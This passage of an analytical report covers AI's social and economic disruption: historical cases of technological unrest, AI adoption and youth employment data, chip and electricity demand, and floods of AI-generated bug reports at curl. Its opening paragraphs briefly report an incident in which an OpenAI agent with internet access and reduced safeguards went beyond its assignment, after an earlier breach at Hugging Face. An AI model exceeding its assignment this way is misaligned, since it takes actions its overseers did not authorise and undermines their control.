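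Like the breach at Hugging Face, this one can reasonably be called an accident, because OpenAI did not intend it and the agent's assignment was harmless. But giving an agent internet access and reduced safeguards creates a foreseeable risk that it will go beyond its assignment. Whether that decision was negligent or reckless depends on what the people who made it knew in June about the behaviour their colleagues had seen in May. People who already knew what had happened made a separate decision to delay telling Australia.

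### Training that OpenAI delayed

In the race model, companies accept more danger to stay ahead of close competitors. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI partly did the opposite by quarantining the model mainly responsible, delaying some of its most advanced training runs and setting stricter alignment requirements for its models. It also wrote that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks would mean pacing its models' capabilities when needed.

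This is some evidence that competitive pressure does not always decide what a company does, because a company that delays training may fall behind its rivals. The evidence is weaker if the delay was short, since a few days of security repairs would have little effect on the company's position.

The decision also challenges the race model less than it first appears to, because that model leaves out regulators, customers and public anger. After one public breach, another could have harmed OpenAI far more than the delay did. An agent that exceeds its instructions is less useful to a business, so in this case safety and sales partly aligned. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but that mainly endangered other people, at a time when nobody was watching the company closely.

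## Historical studies of rapid technological change and unrest

Much of the worry about social disruption concerns machines that work, not the failures that accident investigators study. For earlier technologies, economists have records from thousands of villages and towns, some of which adopted a new machine when others didn't. By comparing them, researchers can estimate how the machine affected jobs and politics, and partly test Polanyi's claim that the speed of a change matters.

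### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Farm labourers in early nineteenth-century England earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating harvested grain with a flail to loosen it from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of about five, and a water-powered machine let one worker do the work of ten. Andrew Meikle invented the machine in 1786, but it was expensive and unreliable at first, and farmers began to buy it in larger numbers only after 1810.

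The "Captain Swing" riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and soon spread across the country, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials in 45 counties. The army eventually suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. That year also brought bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium, so machines were not the only possible cause.

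*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares riots across 9,674 parishes with and without recorded threshing machines. To locate the machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned them and used farming surveys. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

That comparison could understate the effect if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared a riot, or overstate it if some other local condition encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict which parishes would adopt machines. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soil. Light soil thus made a parish more likely to get a machine, for reasons unrelated to how angry its labourers were.

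After adjusting for differences such as population density, they found that a parish entirely on light soil had 0.034 more recorded machines and 0.218 more riots than one entirely on heavy clay. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 6.4 extra riots per recorded machine. Taken literally, this is implausibly high, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. But the records count only advertised machines, and most were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but one had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 extra riots per actual machine, which is still a large effect.

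The main objection is that soil may have affected riots in some other way. For instance, a bad harvest in 1830 could have hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others. Caprettini and Voth show that parishes on light soil had no more unrest than others before 1830, which rules out a long-standing difference but not one that appeared that year. They also had too little data to adjust for Irish immigration or for anger at the Poor Laws, England's early welfare system.

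The effect depended on what else labourers could do. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the soil method doesn't work well on half the sample. But they fit the idea that people are more likely to riot when they can't leave and have no other way to support themselves.

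### Engels' pause

A new technology can leave workers little better off for decades, even without riots. Friedrich Engels described something like this in his 1845 book on the English working class, and Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*. Allen reported that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

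Allen explains the change with a model of the whole economy. New machinery made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Owners saved and invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. In Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about 50% before recovering.

The model reproduces this history well, but Britain's industrial revolution is a single case, and Allen had no similar countries without one to compare it with. Other economists blame the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive. A model that fits the facts without these causes doesn't prove that they were unimportant.

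The facts are also in dispute. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen says. In *Unreal wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf point out that most estimates start from daily wages, although nobody knows how many days people worked. They used payments to workers hired by the year instead, and found higher incomes during the industrial revolution. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares the competing estimates.

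| Source of wage estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen's revision of Feinstein | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

According to the newer data that Crafts prefers, output per worker rose by about 38% over the same period. Wages therefore lagged far behind output on the first two estimates, almost kept up on the third and overtook it on the fourth. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates. Even if the Humphries and Weisdorf figure is right, some of the increase may have come from working more days rather than from higher daily pay.

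Crafts's more important criticism concerns who gained. Suppose a weaver makes 100 rolls of cloth a year, which sell for £1 each, and earns £60. Better machinery then doubles output to 200 rolls, but the price of cloth halves. The employer still takes in £100 and pays £60, so labour's share stays at 60%. A weaver who spends most of that wage on food and rent, whose prices haven't changed, is hardly better off. The gains have gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

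In Britain, the price of exports such as cotton fell quickly. Crafts uses Allen's own wage data but measures labour's share of national income with the prices of what the economy produced, and finds that it rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits' share grew too, mostly at the expense of landowners. Crafts also notes that, judging by earlier experience, rapid population growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, they rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820.

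According to Allen's and Crafts's figures, workers' living standards improved very slowly for about fifty years. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that factory owners took what workers would otherwise have received. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, reasonably uses the slow growth in productivity to argue against pessimism about AI. It also objects to the term "Engels' pause" because of what Engels's followers later did, but that has no bearing on British wages.

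In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, O'Connor doubts that these databases are the right place to look for lessons. The records are patchy, and they leave out child labour, working hours and the loss of independence, which caused some of the most bitter conflicts of the time. A weaver who moved from a cottage to a factory might have earned the same wage but hated the new life.

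### Telephone operators

The records of the American telephone system are much better. In 1920, one of the most common jobs for young American women was operating a switchboard, where they connected each call by plugging in a wire. Over the next twenty years, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network, usually converting each smaller city all at once.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dial telephones by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. About 2% of all jobs for young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mainly hired, disappeared.

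Feigenbaum and Gross followed women from one census to the next to find out what happened to the operators themselves. Because many of the women changed their names when they married, the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to trace them. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

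Ten years later, operators from the converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than expected from the comparison. Many operators would have left within ten years anyway, so these differences are smaller than the loss of a whole occupation might suggest.

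Girls who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of young women with jobs hardly changed, because they found other work. Among young working women, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Many of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

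Serious harm to individuals can therefore go unnoticed in a healthy labour market. For example, a telephone operator might lose her job at 35 and never work again, while an 18-year-old who would once have joined the telephone company becomes a typist. The typist's job would not compensate the operator for her loss, but the employment rate for women aged 16 to 25 would stay the same because it doesn't include women of the operator's age.

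Feigenbaum and Gross checked whether AT&T had converted cities that were already growing, where other jobs would have been easier to find, and found no sign that employment had been rising faster in those cities beforehand. A more serious weakness is that their result is imprecise. The 95% range for the change in young women's employment is roughly −0.8 to +0.9 percentage points. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points of the same population, so the range narrowly includes the possibility that nothing replaced them. The growth of other occupations makes this unlikely, but describing the result as "no effect" is still a little too strong.

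The adjustment also depended on the wider economy. In the cities hit hardest early in the Great Depression, employment among young women did fall after the switch.

### Robots, imports and votes

People who lose work to a machine may vote differently, though most never riot. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied this in Western Europe in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They estimated which occupations a person would probably have had before robots spread, how easy those occupations were to automate, and how quickly that person's country was installing robots. They could not rely on voters' current jobs, because someone who drives a van today may have lost a factory job to a robot ten years ago.

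People with greater exposure by this measure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers adjusted for other influences such as nativism and globalization, which they found interacted with automation. But exposure is only an estimate based on a person's background, and people from old industrial backgrounds may have moved to the right for reasons no survey measured. The researchers told PsyPost they had documented one cause among many. Stanig suspects that the decline of labour unions helps to explain why angry people turned to the right.

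Fear of losing a job may affect politics more than losing it does. Brookings describes research by Thomas Kurer that found workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom who kept their routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. Those who had lost or left such jobs tended to support the left, but were 6% to 15% more likely not to vote. If the same is true of AI, politics could change well before unemployment rises.

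Trade is a useful comparison because it can eliminate jobs quickly without any new machine. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, American factories faced a surge of cheap imported furniture, clothes and toys. A town could lose its largest employer within a few years to a Chinese factory that made the same furniture in much the same way. The harm came from how fast the work moved and how many people in one place had depended on it.

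Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared American counties and congressional districts whose industries were exposed to different levels of Chinese competition. Imports from China might have risen because American factories were already failing, so the researchers looked at which Chinese goods other rich countries were also buying more of. Between 2000 and 2016, more exposed places shifted towards Republican presidential candidates. In elections to Congress, exposed majority-white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

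This method would still give misleading results if something else, such as automation, were shrinking the same industries across rich countries. The authors consider the evidence strong but not definitive.

Trade and robots differ in more than speed. Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition had destroyed entire industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and growing. Their profits could in principle pay for help for workers who lose out. Voters may also resent losing work to another country more than losing it to a machine. Comparing the two therefore can't show how much of the political reaction was due to speed.

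### What made some changes worse than others

Speed alone does not explain which of these changes caused the most unrest. Automatic telephone switching was not the worst case, although a city's operators could lose their jobs overnight and threshing machines took decades to spread. AT&T converted one city at a time over twenty years, and a displaced operator could look for work in an office, a restaurant or another city. A labourer in a remote wheat parish had far fewer options, and most of his neighbours needed the same ones.

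Comparisons between these cases are only suggestive, because American telephone exchanges and English farms differed in too many ways. Comparisons within each study are more convincing. The same threshing machines were associated with fewer riots near manufacturing towns than elsewhere, and the same telephone switches did more harm where the Depression was severe. Both results suggest that the availability of other work strongly affects how much harm a technology does.

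There is less evidence on the effects of relief for displaced workers. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, and that without them unrest is much more likely. This is plausible, but the threshing study could not test it. Some telephone companies asked local businesses to hire their former operators. A survey of 78 displaced operators found that 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company, though many had first been unemployed and then earned less than before. Nobody knows how many would have found work without the companies' help.

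### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI resembles these technologies in that it can do work people are paid for, and its first benefits may go to the firms that own or use it. Experienced workers may again lose more than people who haven't yet chosen a career. As O'Connor points out, though, most rich countries now have universal suffrage, legal trade unions and a welfare state, none of which Britain had in modern form in 1830. These give angry workers alternatives to destroying property.

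The most important difference between AI and mechanical switching is the range of work AI can do. Mechanical switches could connect calls but not type letters, so people who would have become operators could safely turn to typing instead. For a customer service worker who loses a job to AI, the obvious alternative is clerical work, which AI may also be taking over. Software can also reach every city in the same month, which leaves fewer unaffected places to move to.

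The telephone study would also be more reassuring if AI stopped improving. People could then find out which kinds of work AI does badly and train for them, much as young women became secretaries. If AI instead keeps improving as rapidly as it has in 2026, someone might spend two years training for a job that AI can do by the time the course ends.

None of these studies covers the other ways in which AI might disrupt society. Threshing machines could deprive labourers of their winter wages, but AI could also be used to write pamphlets, imitate people's voices or send courts large numbers of complaints.

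The choice of cases can also make unrest look more common than it was. Suppose 100 technologies each eliminated a common job, and 5 of them led to riots. If historians study all 5 of those and only 5 of the others, half of the cases studied will involve a riot, although the true share is 5%. Caprettini and Voth avoid part of this problem by including every parish for which they had data, 86% of which had no riot. But they chose to study 1830 because it saw the largest wave of unrest in English history, and they acknowledge that unrest caused by technological unemployment has been rare.

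Researchers also favour changes that are easy to measure, which can make history look too reassuring. Telephone operation is easy to study because it was one well-defined job that disappeared from each city on a known date. A profession that hires slightly fewer trainees every year has no such date, so researchers cannot easily compare the years before and after the change.

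## Measurements of AI's spread and its effects on jobs and prices

An office's switch to AI has no clear date because employees start using it one at a time, sometimes without telling their employer. Economists have to rely on company user counts, surveys and payroll records, which can seem to disagree because they measure different things.

### How quickly people took it up

At the start of November 2026, an OpenAI executive said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). It had 900 million in late February, CTV News reported, and just over 300 million in December 2024. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

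The two companies' totals aren't comparable. 林 (2026) explains in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* that someone who opens Gemini once in a month counts as a monthly user, whereas weekly figures better reflect habits. Adding the totals would also double-count people who use both products. Google's figure leaves out the Gemini features in Gmail and the search engine's AI Mode, which has more than a billion monthly users.

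Surveys give a better idea of how many people use AI at all. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked thousands of working-age American adults about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They copied the wording of a 1984 government survey about computers. They found that 27% of workers used generative AI for their job in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, 25% used a computer for theirs. They conclude that AI spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC had.

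AI spread much faster if home use is included. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports that almost 40% of adults under 65 were using it within two years. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level, and the PC took about twelve.

Part of the reason is that most people already had a device and an internet connection. The comparison also depends on the chosen start date, since companies were selling access to language models before ChatGPT. It is good evidence that people can try a new AI product very quickly, but weaker evidence that AI changes workplaces faster than computers did.

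A later revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised its estimate of use in late 2024 from 39% of adults to 45%, so a gap of a few points between two surveys may mean little.

### Hours of use and reorganised work

AI users include both people who have asked a chatbot for one recipe and people who supervise AI agents all day, so the same quarterly survey also asks workers how long they use AI and how much time it saves them. The first row below comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* by Bick, Blandin and Deming, and the others come from *Does generative AI save time at work?* on The FRED Blog.

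| Measure, United States | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours that users say it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

More than three in five adults use generative AI, but it assists with only about one in sixteen work hours. That share of work hours is still well above the range for August 2024 that Narayanan and Kapoor cited in "AI as Normal Technology".

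Dividing the last row by the second gives the time saved per weekly user, assuming users work about the same hours as everyone else. It is roughly 2 hours and 15 minutes of a 40-hour week in both periods. Almost all of the increase in time saved therefore came from more people using AI, although the models improved greatly between the two periods. Experienced users could still be saving more time than before, if newcomers use AI for less of their work and so lower the average. People are also bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

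Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed each worker ten important tasks from that worker's occupation and asked which they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but only one occupation in six exceeded 70%, and no single task did. Two people with the same job often work very differently, which matters when judging AI's effects from lists of tasks it could do. "Exposure scores" based on such lists explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerks in particular used AI less than the scores predicted, possibly because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

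Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether surveys ask firms or workers. A Federal Reserve note by Jeffrey Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals in Bick and colleagues' survey said they used it for work. Both figures can be correct, because a share of firms counts a two-person bakery as much as a bank, and employees may use chatbots without their employer's knowledge. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show the reverse.

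Changes in how work is organised are harder to measure than hours, and the best evidence on them comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to change from AI, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and provided training, the figures were 93% and 28%.

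Some jobs also gained new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted AI reported such tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. An accountant who saves an hour on a report and spends it with clients works as long as before, so a big change in the working day may not show up in official figures on hours.

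### Young workers in American payroll records

The most discussed evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). They used anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American companies. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by an estimate of how much language models could affect their tasks, divided the ranking into five groups, and compared employment by age.

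Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, it would be at about 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. The gap between those two levels is the paper's figure of a 19% shortfall. More than half of the shortfall comes from the decline in the exposed occupations, and the rest comes from their not growing as the others did.

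Brynjolfsson and colleagues first measured the gap for young workers at 15%, using data up to July 2025, and it has widened steadily since. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, rather than pushing them out at a higher rate. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people tend to have AI do a task for them rather than help them do it. Base pay hardly changed.

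This is the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators, because people who already had jobs have mostly kept them, while newcomers have fewer entry-level jobs to apply for. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. But hiring fewer juniors now could mean fewer experienced staff later, as with the hospital pharmacists.

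These changes might not show up in national employment totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% decline among those exposed young workers removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

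### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrowed only from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. They had made a similar argument in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office work. The gap also kept growing after interest rates had peaked, which is harder to attribute to higher rates.

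The technology industry hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but this seems to explain little of the decline. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms made the decline only slightly smaller. Over-hiring was not limited to technology, though. In 2020, employment of young workers in exposed occupations as a whole rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. The later decline had erased that gain by late 2022 and then continued for another 17 points, which suggests that it was more than the end of a hiring boom.

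Education is a more serious problem. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and students whose schooling suffered in the pandemic may have been less attractive to employers. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from about 18 points to 9, and in a second sample the remaining gap of 6 points could be due to chance. But language models may be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. We can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right.

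The payroll firms may also be unrepresentative. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points and could have been zero. In the ADP data, it was 13 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. So young people have probably lost ground in exposed white-collar jobs, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and say the findings do not prove that AI is the cause.

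### Chatbot users in Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, rather than comparing occupations that AI might affect. Statistics Denmark let them link their survey to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose chatbot users earned 100 on average before ChatGPT and 108 afterwards, while similar non-users went from 95 to 103. Users earned more in both periods, but both groups gained 8, so the estimated effect of using a chatbot is zero. The method assumes that both groups' earnings would have changed by the same amount without chatbots.

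The estimated effects on earnings and hours were very close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. Adopters were somewhat more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

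The number of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at much the same rate as those that did not, so the decline did not come from workplaces that had adopted AI. The American payroll data can't be used to check this because the firms are anonymous.

### How both findings could be right

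Timing explains part of the contrast. The Danish records stop in December 2024, and Humlum and Vestergaard's March 2026 update did not extend them, while the American records run to June 2026. AI agents that can complete long programming jobs mostly arrived after 2024. But timing can't explain all of the contrast, because a substantial gap had already opened in the ADP data by the end of that year.

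The two studies also measure different things. An average of current workers' pay leaves out graduates who were never hired. The Danish comparison of workplaces covers hiring, but it would miss any effect common to adopters and non-adopters. For example, two accountancy firms may both put off recruiting after reading that AI will soon do juniors' work, although only one of them has bought any AI. AI would then have reduced jobs at both firms, but the comparison would show no difference between them. The comparison is also less clear because so many people used chatbots in workplaces that did nothing to promote them.

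A shared cause unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, would produce the same pattern. The Danish result counts against the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and then need fewer beginners, at least up to the end of 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about 2026. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear evidence that employment had changed in the industries in Europe and the United States that adopted more AI.

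### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Hiring had stalled, but a rate that low suggests that AI had not caused mass unemployment. The job market could still be bad for beginners, particularly if some of them return to university, since people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed.

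Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. The American labour force has roughly 170 million people, so if all of those workers were still unemployed, they would add about 0.12 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

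An employer's explanation is weak evidence of why people lost their jobs. A software company that hired too many people in 2021 may tell investors that it is laying them off because of AI. A publisher that has replaced its translators with AI may call it a restructuring to avoid a boycott. The count of layoffs attributed to AI could therefore be too high or too low, and it may rise only because blaming AI has become more acceptable.

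Employers who honestly attribute layoffs to AI may be acting only on what they hope it will do. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* notes that some companies made mass layoffs because they expected AI to raise productivity dramatically, with mixed results so far. AI caused those job losses in one sense, but they don't show that it could do the work. A count of layoffs attributed to AI could also include staff cut to pay for data centres.

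The biggest gap in Goldman's layoff count is that it omits people who were never hired. A firm that halves its graduate intake and dismisses no one adds nothing to the total, which matters if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that firms have adjusted by cutting hiring.

Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. The layoffs can't be subtracted from this figure to get a net gain of 111,000 jobs, because they are a total over three and a half years, whereas the 319,000 is an estimate of how many extra jobs exist now. The construction work also goes to different people. An electrician in Texas may be earning more than ever while a graphic designer in Chicago looks for work. The electrician's job may also last only as long as the building boom.

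### Memory chips, phones and electricity

AI's growth can raise prices even for people who never use it. Data centres need large amounts of memory, the chips that hold data while a computer works on it. Phones and laptops need these chips too. The market research firm IDC says supply agreements and AI orders already placed take up about half of the available manufacturing capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

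IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones costing less than $200 in 2027, a third of the 533 million they shipped in 2025.

The average price of a phone can rise just because fewer cheap phones are sold. Suppose half of all phones cost $150 and half cost $650, for an average of $400. If the cheap ones shrink to a quarter of sales, the average rises 31% to $525, even though neither phone's price has changed. This doesn't affect someone who wanted the $650 phone, but it may leave someone who could only afford the $150 one without a phone. The average doesn't show who bears the burden, but the forecast for cheap phones suggests that much of it falls on poorer buyers.

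These are partly forecasts, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. But chip factories take years to build, so this is a fairly clear case of demand growing faster than an industry can adjust.

Electricity supply adjusts slowly as well. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Their use would grow by about 16% a year. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours.

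Data centres' demand for electricity is geographically concentrated, which a worldwide total doesn't show. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now support, and the IEA expects that some will never be built. A town whose substation has no spare capacity may have to choose between a data centre and a factory, even if a town 200 miles away is unaffected.

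The IEA also lists late grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that assembles chips into usable parts) as constraints on AI's growth. By Polanyi's reasoning, a five-year wait for a power line might help by giving people more time to adapt. But that benefit would be accidental, and people could still use existing data centres.

### Wider use or stronger models

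Most of these figures can't show whether the changes came from more people using AI or from AI getting better, because both happened at once. The gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19% while millions of people started using AI and companies released much stronger models. Better models also attract users, so some of the growth in use comes from AI getting better.

Comparing places at the same time helps separate the effect of using AI from the effect of better models, because the same models are on sale everywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their residents used Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This suggests that use itself has an effect, although heavy-use states may differ in other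 ways, such as having more technology firms. The Danish study, however, compared users and non-users of the same generation of chatbots and found no effect. Neither comparison is recent or detailed enough to settle the question.

There is stronger evidence that use would keep growing even if models did not improve. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, and that workers who do one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn how to use AI and then find further uses for it. Some of this pattern might arise because keen users start earlier and use AI for more tasks. But if learning is part of the explanation, people would keep finding new uses for a model that never changed.

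An experiment could separate the effect of using AI at all from the effect of using a better model. A bank with 300 branches could randomly give 100 of them no AI for a year, 100 a model from 2025, and 100 a model from 2026. The difference in hiring between the first two groups would measure the first effect, and the difference between the last two would measure the second. Few banks would want to keep AI from 100 branches for a year, but a company that introduces AI gradually could easily choose the order by lottery.

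The bank's experiment would still miss effects on its competitors and on graduates who gave up applying. To measure those effects, researchers would need something like the data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as ideal, which is frequent records of every worker in the country, including age and occupation. If those records were linked to data on which AI models each employer uses and how much, researchers could follow the same firms through the release of a new model. Denmark already has much of the necessary data.

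For electricity and memory, operators would have to report how much of their equipment trains new models and how much runs existing ones for customers. A halt in AI development might bring prices down quickly if most of the equipment trains new models, but phones could stay expensive for years if most of it runs existing ones.

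## Institutions facing a flood of AI-generated submissions

Journals, courts and grant agencies have long relied on the time it takes to write a paper, claim or application to limit how many they receive. AI has removed much of that writing time, but most of the checking time remains. Suppose a grant application takes 40 hours to write and 4 hours to review. If AI cuts the writing to 2 hours, each application takes twice as long to review as to write. The licensing office with the growing queue was an invented example, but several real institutions have now published figures.

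The effort of writing a paper also discouraged people from submitting weak work. Suppose an accepted paper is worth 1,000 hours of work to its author. If the paper takes 200 hours to write, submitting it is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 20%. If AI cuts the writing time to 10 hours, the chance only has to be above 1%. An honest author can therefore start submitting much weaker work.

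The effort of writing a submission used to keep out good work as well as bad. A researcher who writes in a foreign language and has nobody to help her might need 1,200 hours to write a paper, so she wouldn't submit it even if it were certain to be accepted. With AI to help her, she might submit it. A flood can contain both good and bad submissions, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each. Most senders mean no harm, and AI has been able to write passable text for years.

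### Reports of software flaws

Some of the most detailed figures come from curl, a free data-transfer program built into phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a security flaw to the project, and from 2019 it paid for real ones. *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) covers the early years. The report volumes for later years come from two posts by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The last column is the product of the two before it.

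| Period | Reports a month | Confirmed as security flaws | Confirmed flaws a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2024 | About 6 | 15.4% | About 0.9 |
| 2025 | About 15 | Under 5% | Under 0.8 |
| Spring 2026 | About 30 | 15% to 16% | About 5 |

In 2025, the open-source project curl received more than twice as many security reports as before, but they probably didn't reveal any more real flaws. Many described functions that didn't exist or crashes that never happened. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

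AI alone doesn't explain why this happened to curl. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, found that other open-source projects that paid for reports of flaws, such as Ruby and Rails, had flat or slightly falling numbers over the same period. Their reporters could use the same AI tools.

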